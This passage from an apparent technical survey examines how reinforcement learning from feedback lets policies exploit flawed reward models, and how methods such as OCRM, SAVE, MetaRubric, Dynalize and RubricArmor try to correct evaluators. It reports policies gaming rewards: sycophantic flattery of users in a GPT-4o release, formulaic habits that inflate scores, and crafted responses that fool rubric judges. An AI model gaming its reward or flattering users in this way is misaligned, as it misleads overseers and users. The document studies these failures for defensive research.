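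The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Training directly on correctness made the models more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the imperfect reward caused the result.

These are the judgements that the next round of iterated RLHF would collect. A reward model retrained on them would score well-argued wrong answers highly, and the human audit of an AI judge would contain the same mistake. Wen and colleagues didn't run a second round, and they gave judges little time to check passages of about 5,000 tokens. The dataset's correct answers came from people without a time limit, so giving judges more time should help, though it would also make every round more expensive.

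More time won't remove errors that come from what people like, such as responses that agree with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if the reward model, on average, scores agreement higher than correction, a small amount of training makes a policy agree more often with users' false beliefs. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and made the policy's behaviour drift.

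A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose raters choose an agreeable response over an equally well-written correction 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward gap of 0.2. If the original policy agrees half the time, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta=0.1$ agrees 88% of the time. New judgements from the same raters would produce the same gap, so retraining the evaluator on them wouldn't correct the bias. If the next round also used the latest policy as its reference, the rate of agreement would rise to 98%.

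But preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families, using three benchmarks, in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Each of these pipelines had a single preference stage, though, so we can't infer from these results what repeated rounds of feedback from users would do.

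OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

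The account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI made several changes at once, but it does explain why the company's checks missed the problem. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, whose ratings and choices suggested they liked it. These users were likely to share the preferences behind the new reward, so their approval was weak evidence that the reward was sound. The company's standard evaluations also looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. The company has since committed to blocking releases over concerns like these, even when tests with users look good.

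## Correcting the evaluator without new judgements

New judgements are expensive, and the people who give them sometimes reward the wrong thing. Several methods are therefore meant to keep the reward model accurate using only the old judgements, the policy's new responses and the reward model's own scores.

Methods that correct the evaluator without new judgements cannot supply evidence that the old judgements lack. Suppose no old comparison includes a story with a moral, and two groups of readers agree about everything except that one loves morals and the other hates them. Both groups would have given the developer the same data. Any method that asks them nothing further would train the same reward model for both, and that model would be wrong for at least one group. These methods can still help by using evidence that ordinary training neglects, or by adding an assumption, such as that similar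 stories deserve similar scores.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues call their method Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM). It retrains the reward model on the old pairs but gives more weight to those the current policy would be likely to write. A pair's weight is the product of the density ratios of its two responses:

$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi_t(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_t(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

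Here $\pi_0$ is the supervised policy that wrote the pairs. The judge's preferences don't appear because they don't depend on which policy wrote the stories.

The straight-line reward model learned from stories of 200, 300 and 400 words. If the policy now writes mostly stories of 300 and 400 words, reweighting those stories lowers the line's slope from 4 points per hundred words to about 3, which is more accurate at those lengths. But no choice of weights can make the slope negative, because quality falls only beyond 500 words and none of the old stories is that long.

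Retraining after every policy update would take too long, so OCRM works in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the old pairs, then train the policy against it with PPO for 100,000 samples.
2. Compute each old pair's weight under the current policy and train a new reward model on the weighted pairs.
3. Make the current policy the new KL reference, and reset PPO's value model and optimiser.
4. Train the policy for another 100,000 samples, then return to step 2.

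The reference moves because the new reward model should be most accurate near the current policy. Each retraining took about 52 minutes on eight GPUs, and a three-stage run took 19% longer than ordinary PPO. Shorter stages gave worse final results, perhaps because the value model is inaccurate for a while after each reset.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with exact weights and enough old pairs, the reward model becomes as accurate on the current policy's pairs as its capacity allows. But the error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, and exact weights for whole responses can be extremely large.

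The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator, first to label about 278,000 pairs and then to measure how often each policy's responses beat the dataset's reference responses.

| Task and policy | DPO | PPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
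| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO in place of PPO) | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

OCRM beat PPO in every row, by 9 to 28 points on summaries and about 3 on chat after three stages. Only the first row averages several seeds. The result also held when GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final verdicts, with the win rate rising from 57.0% to 70.4%. Variety fell slightly, from 11.9 to 11.3 distinct meanings among 20 chat responses.

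### What produces OCRM's gain

These gains are substantial, but the weights may contribute little to them. Exact weights would let a few pairs dominate, so Ackermann and colleagues raised every weight to the power 0.001. The current policy is about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the old one to write a pair with a log-ratio of 100, but the pair's weight is then only $e^{0.1}\approx1.1$. In the earlier example, this power makes an old story with a moral count about 0.6% more than one without, whereas an exact correction would count it about 430 times as much.

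The weights were even flatter in the language-model experiments. These compared the current policy with a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% current policy, which limits the ratio to 10 before it is raised to the power of 0.001. A pair's weight therefore cannot exceed about 1.002, although it still drops to about 0.9 at a log-ratio of −100. The paper likens this power to averaging the ratios token by token, but averaging over a 106-token response would correspond to a power of about 0.009.

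If the weights were mainly responsible for the results, win rates should vary with the power in some regular way. Without the mixture, two-stage win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% at powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. There is no trend, and the scatter gives a rough idea of how much a single run can vary.

An ablation on summaries with Pythia 1B, using one seed, separates some of the other changes:

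| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value model and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained, with the original reward model unchanged. The remaining 4.2 points may come from the weights or from retraining alone. A second reward model trained on the same pairs could make different random errors, so the policy would no longer be rewarded for exploiting the first model's errors. Retraining with every weight set to 1 would separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test.

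Three of the same researchers later studied the effect of moving the reference alone. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), they kept the reward model frozen and periodically reset the KL reference to the current policy. On summaries, this raised Pythia 1B's win rate under GRPO from 62.2% to 78.1%. OCRM's win rate in its main experiment was lower, but the algorithm and tuning differed. Two other models gained 8 and 16 points, and Qwen2.5 1.5B lost half a point.

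This result is surprising because a moving reference lets the policy drift further from the data a frozen reward model was trained on. In theory, resetting the reference $i$ times gives the same optimal policy as dividing the KL coefficient by $i$. But no fixed coefficient the team tried matched the resets, so a weaker penalty doesn't explain the benefit.

After each reset, the score rises quickly and then levels off. Their explanation is that if training continues, the policy moves towards a flatter region, where small changes to its weights hardly affect the score. In their experiment, the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses fell at the same time. A plausible reason is that when two nearly identical responses get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong. On this account, the policy moves to where the unchanged evaluator is more accurate.

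The team then penalised steep regions directly by adding the size of the policy's gradient to the objective. On chat with a 3-billion-parameter policy, this reached a win rate of 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for a KL penalty and 49.2% for reference resets, so resets are not always better than a fixed reference. Checking for flatness can't reveal an error that changes smoothly. For example, the straight-line reward model's scores never jump between similar stories, but it still ranks all the long ones backwards.

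### Training the reward model on its own grades

Reweighting uses only old responses. To learn from new ones without asking a judge, the reward model needs another source of labels, and one of OCRM's baselines uses agreement among the policy's own responses. The policy writes ten responses to a prompt, and another model groups those with the same meaning. The method then takes the preferred response from the largest group and the rejected one from another group. In Ackermann and colleagues' reimplementation, Pythia 1B trained this way averaged a win rate of 57.1% on summaries, below PPO's 62.9%, with large differences between seeds.

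Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, have the reward model grade the responses itself. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model, called the value anchor. The anchor $V(x)$ predicts the average score of the current policy's responses to a prompt $x$. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scores them.
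2. SAVE subtracts the anchor from each score. It labels a response good if the difference is positive and bad if it is negative.
3. It discards responses whose scores are too close to the anchor, along with prompts that don't have both good and bad responses left.
4. The reward model learns to score good responses further above the anchor and bad ones further below it. The anchor moves towards the average score for each prompt.
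5. The policy trains on the updated scores.

The filter starts by requiring a difference of at least 1.1 points and lowers this minimum to zero halfway through training. Suppose again that a story's true quality and the reward model's error each have a standard deviation of 1. A label based on whether the score is above average is then right 75% of the time. About 44% of stories score at least 1.1 points from the average, and for these the label is right 89% of the time.

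These cleaner labels still come from the reward model's own ratings, so it isn't obvious how training on them could correct its errors. The best explanation is that the model generalises. If its errors are unrelated from one story to the next, they tend to cancel out as it learns what the highly rated stories have in common. But if it overrates every story with a moral, training reinforces the error, because morals are part of what those stories have in common. The filter doesn't help here, because a badly overrated story scores far above the anchor.

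The loss for the good responses, $Y^+$, does have one corrective effect:

$$\mathcal{L}_+ = -\frac{1}{|Y^+|}\sum_{y\in Y^+}\log\frac{e^{R(x,y)}}{e^{V(x)}+\sum_{y'\in Y^+}e^{R(x,y')}}$$

The loss is lowest when all the good responses have equal scores well above the anchor. Suppose the anchor is 0, the trick story from earlier scores 10, and three other stories score 2 each. The update lowers the 10 and raises the others. This reduces the exaggeration, but the trick story still counts as a good response, and nothing in the loss pushes its score below the anchor.

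### What SAVE improved

Wang and colleagues started with a 3-billion-parameter reward model already trained on a large set of labelled preferences. They tested it on six benchmarks, where it mostly had to pick the best of several responses.

| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 76.0% |
| More training on labelled offline pairs | 76.4% |
| Trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring new responses | 76.1% |
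| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5% |
| SAVE without the relaxing filter | 76.6% |
| SAVE | 77.3% |
| Group's average score used in place of the learned anchor | 68.6% |

These figures come from runs in which Qwen3-4B wrote the new responses. With a weaker policy, SAVE reached 76.7%. With Qwen3-4B and two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, it reached 76.8% and 76.5%. The paper gives no error bars. The gain is small, and SAVE's advantage over ordinary offline training is about as large as the effect of changing the algorithm.

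The last row shows how badly self-grading can fail. Using the group's average as the anchor guarantees that some responses count as bad, even if all 16 are good. In the paper's example, two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", score 7.469 and 7.719. The learned anchor is 5.375, so SAVE labels both good. An average close to their scores could fall between them, which would label one answer bad and teach the reward model to prefer one wording. This suggests that SAVE works partly because its anchor is an imperfect predictor. A perfect one would nearly equal the group's average and might cause the same problem.

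The SAVE reward model also helped train better policies. On AlpacaEval 2, ordinary GRPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 51.68%. The policy trained alongside the reward model reached 53.28%, and a new policy trained against the finished reward model reached 54.24%. The closed loop therefore produced a better evaluator, but the best policy was trained with that evaluator after the loop had ended. SAVE added three hours to a 26-hour run.

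None of these tests measures whether the reward model became more accurate on the policy's latest responses, which was the original problem. They use fixed benchmarks, and the Cooper experiments described earlier showed that a fixed benchmark can miss such a change.

### The minimax argument

Wang and colleagues also argue that the policy automatically finds useful training examples for the reward model. They describe training as a game:

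$$\min_{\eta}\max_{\theta}\;\Big[\mathcal{R}(\eta,\theta)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

The reward model, with weights $\eta$, tries to reduce its self-grading loss $\mathcal{R}$, and the policy, with weights $\theta$, tries to increase it. In practice the policy trains only to get high scores. The paper proves that a small step towards higher scores also increases the bracketed expression, provided that three conditions hold:

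- The step increases the reward model's average squared error on the policy's responses.
- The self-grading loss rises by at least some fixed multiple of that increase.
- The change in the KL penalty doesn't cancel the rise.

The first condition is plausible, since it describes overoptimisation, and a small enough $\beta$ can satisfy the third. The argument depends mostly on the second, which can fail completely because the loss depends only on differences between the scores and the anchor. Suppose the reward model overrates stories with morals by 5 points and the policy has learned to put a moral in every story. Every score is then 5 points too high, and the squared error is 25 if there are no other errors. But the anchor has also risen by 5 points, so the loss is the same as if morals had no effect on the score. The policy exploits the reward model's error, as the argument requires, but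 the reward model gets no signal to correct it.

The lower accuracy with a frozen policy gives the argument some support, since it suggests that a changing policy supplies more useful examples. The result doesn't test the second condition.

### Shared features and hidden states

Two other methods use unlabelled responses to change what the reward model pays attention to. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model on labelled text from one domain and unlabelled text from another. Their method, DIAL, adds a critic that estimates how far apart the two kinds of text are in the model's internal representations. The model learns to predict the labels while making that distance small. Wu and Choudhury prove that the error on the new domain is at most

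$$\text{error on the old domain} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the domains (the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other) and $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change.

Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labels were in English and the test was in Korean, Thai or Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when the labelled text was clean and the test text was noisy. With only ten labelled examples, it rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. The gains were less impressive from short arguments to long essays, where two simpler methods had slightly higher rank correlations.

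A developer could treat the policy's old and new responses as the two domains, though Wu and Choudhury didn't test this. The method suits changes that don't affect quality, such as a change of language, but it could do harm if the policy has changed in a way that does. In the straight-line example, making the old short stories look like the new long ones would mean ignoring length, the only thing that determines their quality.

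*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors the policy computes as it processes text. The method, R2M, combines these states with the reward model's own representation of each response and relies more on the hidden states as training proceeds. After each policy update, R2M retrains only the small layers that combine the two and produce the score. Each training pair consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, so the labels again come from the reward model itself.

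Huang and colleagues report that R2M raised length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.9 to 6.1 points over the same algorithm without it. When Wang and colleagues used R2M as a baseline for SAVE, R2M added only 0.3 points with Qwen3-4B. With a smaller policy it added 1.1 points, but the raw win rate fell by 3.4 points. Hidden states may give the reward model information about how the policy has changed, but not about whether people like the change.

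### When the evaluator and the policy share an error

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that when a reward model and a policy learn from each other, this co-adaptation can stabilise their shared blind spots instead of removing them. The story with a compulsory moral is a simple case. The reward model gives higher scores to stories with morals, and the policy always includes one. A developer who watches only the scores and losses can't distinguish this from success.

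The risk is greatest when a model trains on its own judgements, as in the self-rewarding experiments described earlier. The model's judging may also improve more slowly than its writing, which can stall progress. An extension called meta-rewarding has the model judge its own judgements, but those second judgements can have the same blind spots.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, use one model for both roles but keep giving it outside evidence. Each training batch combines three kinds of task:

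- **Preference data:** the model ranks existing responses and earns a reward for matching the labelled order.
- **Reasoning problems:** the model answers mathematics and programming questions, and a program checks the answers.
- **Open-ended instructions:** the model writes eight responses, scores them itself, and uses those scores as rewards.

For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on the first two kinds, so it learns to judge before it starts grading itself. When trained on equal amounts of all three, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.24 for a policy trained against a separate, frozen reward model.

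The model's ability to judge depended heavily on the preference data. On RewardBench, a test of picking the better response, the base model scored 57.22. Training on reasoning and self-graded instructions alone raised the score only to 62.39, while mixtures that included preference data scored between 84.70 and 85.31. This is strong evidence that the model didn't learn to judge well from its own grades.

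The experiment does not fully support the survey's conclusion that human preference data is a strict prerequisite. Lu and colleagues limit their claim to training that starts from a base model. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 78.50 without this training, and SAVE started from a reward model that was already good. The outside data also doesn't all have to come from people, since URPO's preference data includes UltraFeedback, which an AI labelled. Finally, the experiment measured how well the model judged standard test responses when trained without preference data. It did not test whether the model's writing and judging had converged on a shared error.

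URPO's success suggests that continuing to replay labelled comparisons while the model trains on its own grades is a fairly low-effort safeguard. If self-grading starts to reverse a preference that the old data covers well, training on the replayed pairs counteracts the change. SAVE lacks this safeguard because it uses labelled preferences only to train its initial reward model.

Replay protects much less against errors in judging what the policy has only recently learned to write. A reward model that misjudged all 20 or so old pairs that test for a moral would lose 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on the 10,000 replayed pairs, so the signal to correct it would be very weak. A small audit of the policy's current stories, like the one described earlier, would be far more likely to expose the mistake.

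## Revising written criteria and penalties during training

If an audit shows that a reward model overrates stories with morals, correcting it takes new comparisons and another round of training. If the evaluator is a judge with a written rubric, it may be enough to add a sentence such as "the story does not end by lecturing the reader", which the judge can apply to the next batch. Language models can write these sentences, so developers can revise a rubric throughout a training run.

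This also brings in information from outside the loop, which a reward model that grades itself lacks. A separate language model that reads the policy's stories may detect an error that the policy and its evaluator share, although it may also favour stories with morals.

### Comparing responses to find missing criteria

Rubric scores can mislead because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits one. A common way to find either problem is to compare two responses and ask what the rubric missed. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods that differ in which responses they compare.

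OnlineRubrics (2025) compares responses from the current policy with responses from a reference policy and turns the differences into new criteria. If the current policy ends 30% of its bear stories with a moral and the reference policy almost never does, this comparison should make the morals easy to spot. DR Tulu (2025), a project on models that research questions on the web, compares all the current policy's responses to the same prompt with each other. This can suggest a positive criterion for something the better responses do, or a negative one that penalizes a fault in the worse ones, but it can't reveal a fault that every response shares.

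Li and colleagues argue that both methods can pick up incidental differences because neither compares the policy's responses with one known to be good. CARE adds such a response, called an anchor. GPT-4.1 writes the anchors before training, with the rubric in view, and the training set includes only prompts whose anchors two other models both accepted. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a judge scores them with the current rubric.
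2. A language model compares the highest-scoring response with the anchor.
3. If the response earned credit through a trick, the language model rewrites the exploited criterion or adds a "resist" criterion that forbids the trick.
4. If there is no trick, it finds the most important difference in quality and uses it to add or sharpen a criterion.
5. GRPO updates the policy using the revised rubric.

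Steps 3 and 4 resemble the "patch" and "upgrade" in AMARIS. Examining the highest-scoring response makes sense because selecting by score concentrates the evaluator's errors there.

A response that breaks any resist criterion gets a reward of zero. If the criteria were averaged instead, a story that met ten ordinary criteria and broke one resist criterion would still get 10/11, or 0.91, which might be the best score in its group. The veto removes the reward for the trick, but it also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. With four resist criteria and an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each, about 19% of stories that break none of them would still get zero.

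Li and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models for 300 steps. Of the methods they tested, which included fixed rubrics and OnlineRubrics, only CARE had a win rate against GPT-4.1's anchors that kept rising throughout training. CARE also scored best on three instruction-following benchmarks. The win rate somewhat favours CARE, because CARE trains the policy on qualities drawn from comparisons with GPT-4.1's writing. The loop is also only partly closed, because the anchors never change.

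### Revising criteria after the policy's mistakes

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) focuses on judges that give credit for things a response doesn't contain. In one example, the rubric requires the model to ask where a patient lives, but the judge gives credit when the model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions. To measure how common this is, Fan and Yoon had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a criterion from 1,000 responses that had earned credit for it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 70%.

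MetaRubric trains the policy in stages and keeps the rubric fixed within each one. For every criterion, the judge separately scores whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of these scores counts. At the end of a stage, the method revises the rubric in two ways:

- **Weights:** Criteria that the policy fails more often than average gain weight. A group's weight is multiplied by $e^{\eta(L_g-\bar L)}$, where $L_g$ is its failure rate, $\bar L$ is the average failure rate and $\eta$ is a step size. If the policy fails one group 60% of the time and the average is 40%, the weight rises by 22% at $\eta=1$. Limits prevent a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one.
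- **Wording:** A language model uses the policy's responses to rewrite an ambiguous criterion. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". MetaRubric keeps the new wording only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on held-out responses and a separate check finds that the requirement itself hasn't changed.

These checks matter because a criterion written from the policy's own outputs could drift towards whatever the policy already does. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) also note in their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, that the validity of such criteria depends on outside observation or verification.

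On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, MetaRubric was 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points more accurate than GRPO with a fixed judge. It beat the best of three other reinforcement-learning algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, so a better algorithm could have produced most of the gain over GRPO.

The ablations provide better evidence that the revisions helped. The table covers the 4-billion-parameter models on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult set of medical conversations, and MMOral-OPG, which asks about dental X-rays. The frozen-rubric scores are calculated from the drops that Fan and Yoon report.

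| Training | HealthBench-Hard | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| GRPO with a fixed judge | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| MetaRubric with its rubric frozen | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| New policy trained on MetaRubric's final rubric | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |

A new policy trained on the final rubric gained only 5% and 21% as much as the policy that had trained while the rubric changed, and it did worse than ordinary GRPO. One explanation is that the final rubric emphasises what a well-trained policy still gets wrong, which may not be what a new policy needs to learn. SAVE, discussed in the last section, gave the opposite result, with the finished reward model training a better policy than the loop had. SAVE's updates may have made its evaluator better in general, while MetaRubric's may have fitted the rubric to a particular stage of training. Each of Fan and Yoon's results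 comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

### Dynalize: adding penalties to a reward model

Some qualities are hard to express as criteria, and a reward model trained on people's preferences may capture them anyway. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, therefore keep a frozen reward model and subtract penalties for the bad habits it encourages. Their method, Dynalize, uses the reward

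$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list of penalties in force at step $t$. The term $h_j$ is 1 if a judge finds the behaviour that penalty $j$ describes and 0 otherwise. The experiments set $\lambda$ to 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a half-point lead raises a response's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 62%. One penalty therefore cancels the gain from a habit with that effect, but a habit that raises the chance above 62% still increases the reward overall.

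The penalty list changes during training:

1. Every five steps, Dynalize samples 32 responses from the previous batch, two for each of 16 prompts.
2. A large language model, GLM 5.2, reads them along with their scores. It looks for flaws that the reward model seems to reward and describes each one so that a judge can check for it in a single response.
3. A proposed penalty needs evidence from at least two prompts. A second check discards it if an existing penalty already covers the behaviour. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
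4. A smaller model checks every new response against the whole list in one pass.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses trigger it.

The search for new penalties runs in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it. However, checking every response takes more computation.

A penalty works best before a habit becomes universal, because GRPO compares each response with the others in its group. Suppose 60% of the responses in a group begin with "Okay" and each is penalized 0.5 for it. Their advantages fall by 0.2, and those of the other responses rise by 0.3. If every response began with "Okay", all the scores would fall by 0.5 and the advantages would stay the same, so the penalty would have no effect until the policy happened to write a different opening.

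### What the penalties changed

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, on two tasks, each for 200 steps of 512 responses. The first was replying to people in counselling, with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The second was writing short stories, with a reward model trained on readers' preferences. The researchers estimated true quality with MindEval, which rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which rates stories from 0 to 100.

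| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The policies trained without penalties earned higher rewards but ended with worse benchmark scores. Even their best scores were lower than Dynalize's final scores, so stopping their training early would not have matched Dynalize. Dynalize's scores also fell somewhat after their peak, so it reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

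Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty covered the habit. Almost all the final stories written without penalties contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. An occasional "Okay" is harmless, so a judge reading one reply at a time would have little reason to object. The problem is clear only to someone who reads many replies together.

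The 20 penalties found in counselling also covered more substantial faults, such as asking several questions at once or explaining psychology that nobody had asked about. Without penalties, the final policy's replies showed more than four of these faults on average, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. That comparison is biased in Dynalize's favour because its policy had trained against the same list and the same judge. The benchmark scores are better evidence, but they aren't fully independent, since GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the benchmarks. When two other models rated the same counselling conversations, Dynalize led by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2. The paper reports no such check for the stories.

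About half of the late improvement in counselling came from one of MindEval's five scales, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic language. Dynalize's lead was 1.14 points on that scale and 0.19 on clinical accuracy. This pattern matches the faults the penalties described, and suggests that Dynalize mostly kept the policy from developing bad habits rather than greatly improving its clinical skill.

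Removing a penalty can also let the habit it discouraged return. In the story run, a penalty for excessive length entered the list at step 25 and again at step 45. A longer test before removal might prevent this, but the judge would have a longer list to check.

Baldo and colleagues also had the policy write up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient. The reward model's input then included the repeated phrases in the earlier replies. Without penalties, the benchmark score still rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept rising.

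### Why retraining on the penalties was not enough

Baldo and colleagues also tried to train the reward model itself to avoid the errors that the penalties target. They made about 15,000 new preference pairs from counselling replies written during training. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt. The preferred reply triggered no penalties and had an old reward-model score above the 75th percentile, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples and trained a new reward model.

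The new reward model's test accuracy was 78.61%, almost the same as the old one's 78.48%. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy against it without penalties, the benchmark score again rose and then fell. Running Dynalize with the new reward model produced 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the first set.

The two lists overlap more than that suggests. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both under the same name, and both include restating what the person just said and explaining the clinical rationale at length. Retraining seems not to have fully removed some of the old exploits. Other faults were new, including replies as short as "Night." Many of the original penalties targeted long-winded replies, so the new pairs may have trained the reward model to overrate short ones.

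Iterated RLHF relies on fresh judgements, so this result may not apply to it. Here, the labels came from the penalty list and the old reward model's scores, and no person compared the replies again. Suppose the old reward model also overrates replies that flatter the patient, and no penalty covers flattery. Choosing winners that the old model scored highly will tend to select flattering replies, so the new pairs could strengthen that error while correcting others.

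The test also covered only one round of retraining, whereas Wolf and colleagues' simulations improved over several rounds of fresh judgements. Baldo and colleagues show that a list of known faults is a poor substitute for new judgements of overall quality, but they did not test whether 15,000 fresh judgements from psychologists would have worked better.

### Preparing for exploits before they appear

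All of these methods are limited because they react to what the policy has already written. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that Dynalize can't prevent an exploit before it appears. It may also miss a rare one for some time, because a new penalty needs examples from two of the 16 sampled prompts. If a habit occurs independently in 1% of responses, a given sample has only about a 4% chance of containing enough examples. The chance rises to 47% if the habit occurs in 5% of responses and 84% if it occurs in 10%. Even with enough examples, the language model has to recognise the habit as a fault.

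Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the exploits before training starts. They criticise earlier methods for refining rubrics with whatever responses are available, instead of responses that deliberately exploit the rubric. Their method, RubricArmor, has language models attack and repair each prompt's rubric:

1. An attacker writes a bad response that should get full marks.
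2. A judge confirms that it does, and another model confirms that the response has a serious defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric so that the response loses marks.
4. A reviewer checks that the revision catches the defect and keeps the other valid criteria.

This continues for up to seven rounds but stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says the city is in Asia. The original rubric checks only the city's name, so the response gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the city's location.

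The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. The best competing method reached 74.0%, and rubrics written in one attempt reached 70.1%. Concrete attacks were important, since accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing a response. RubricArmor also produced the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons after reinforcement learning, though many of the leads were small.

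Those experiments don't track a proxy and a gold score throughout training, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues call their evidence on reward hacking indirect. The approach would probably also miss exploits that are visible only across many responses, because it examines one response at a time. A single reply beginning with "Okay" has no serious defect for the attacker to demonstrate. The rubric then stays fixed during training, so a policy that finds an exploit the attacker missed can keep using it.

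Another option is to make the rubric a less predictable target. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the criteria unchanged but ignore a random selection of them at each training step. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the judge's verdict is $s_k$, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts at that step and 0 if it doesn't. All responses to the same prompt face the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

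Dropping criteria at random doesn't change which responses score higher on average, because it multiplies every expected advantage by the share of criteria kept, before GRPO rescales the rewards. But it adds more noise to some advantages than to others. Suppose two stories each score 0.5 points above their group's average. One gets its whole lead from a single criterion, while the other leads by 0.125 on each of four equally weighted criteria. With half the criteria dropped at random, both have an expected lead of 0.25, but the standard deviation is 0.25 for the first and 0.125 for the second. The policy therefore gets a less consistent signal from a trick that satisfies one criterion than from a broad improvement. The team presents this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

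Qwen3 models were trained against GPT-4o-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model on separate benchmarks.

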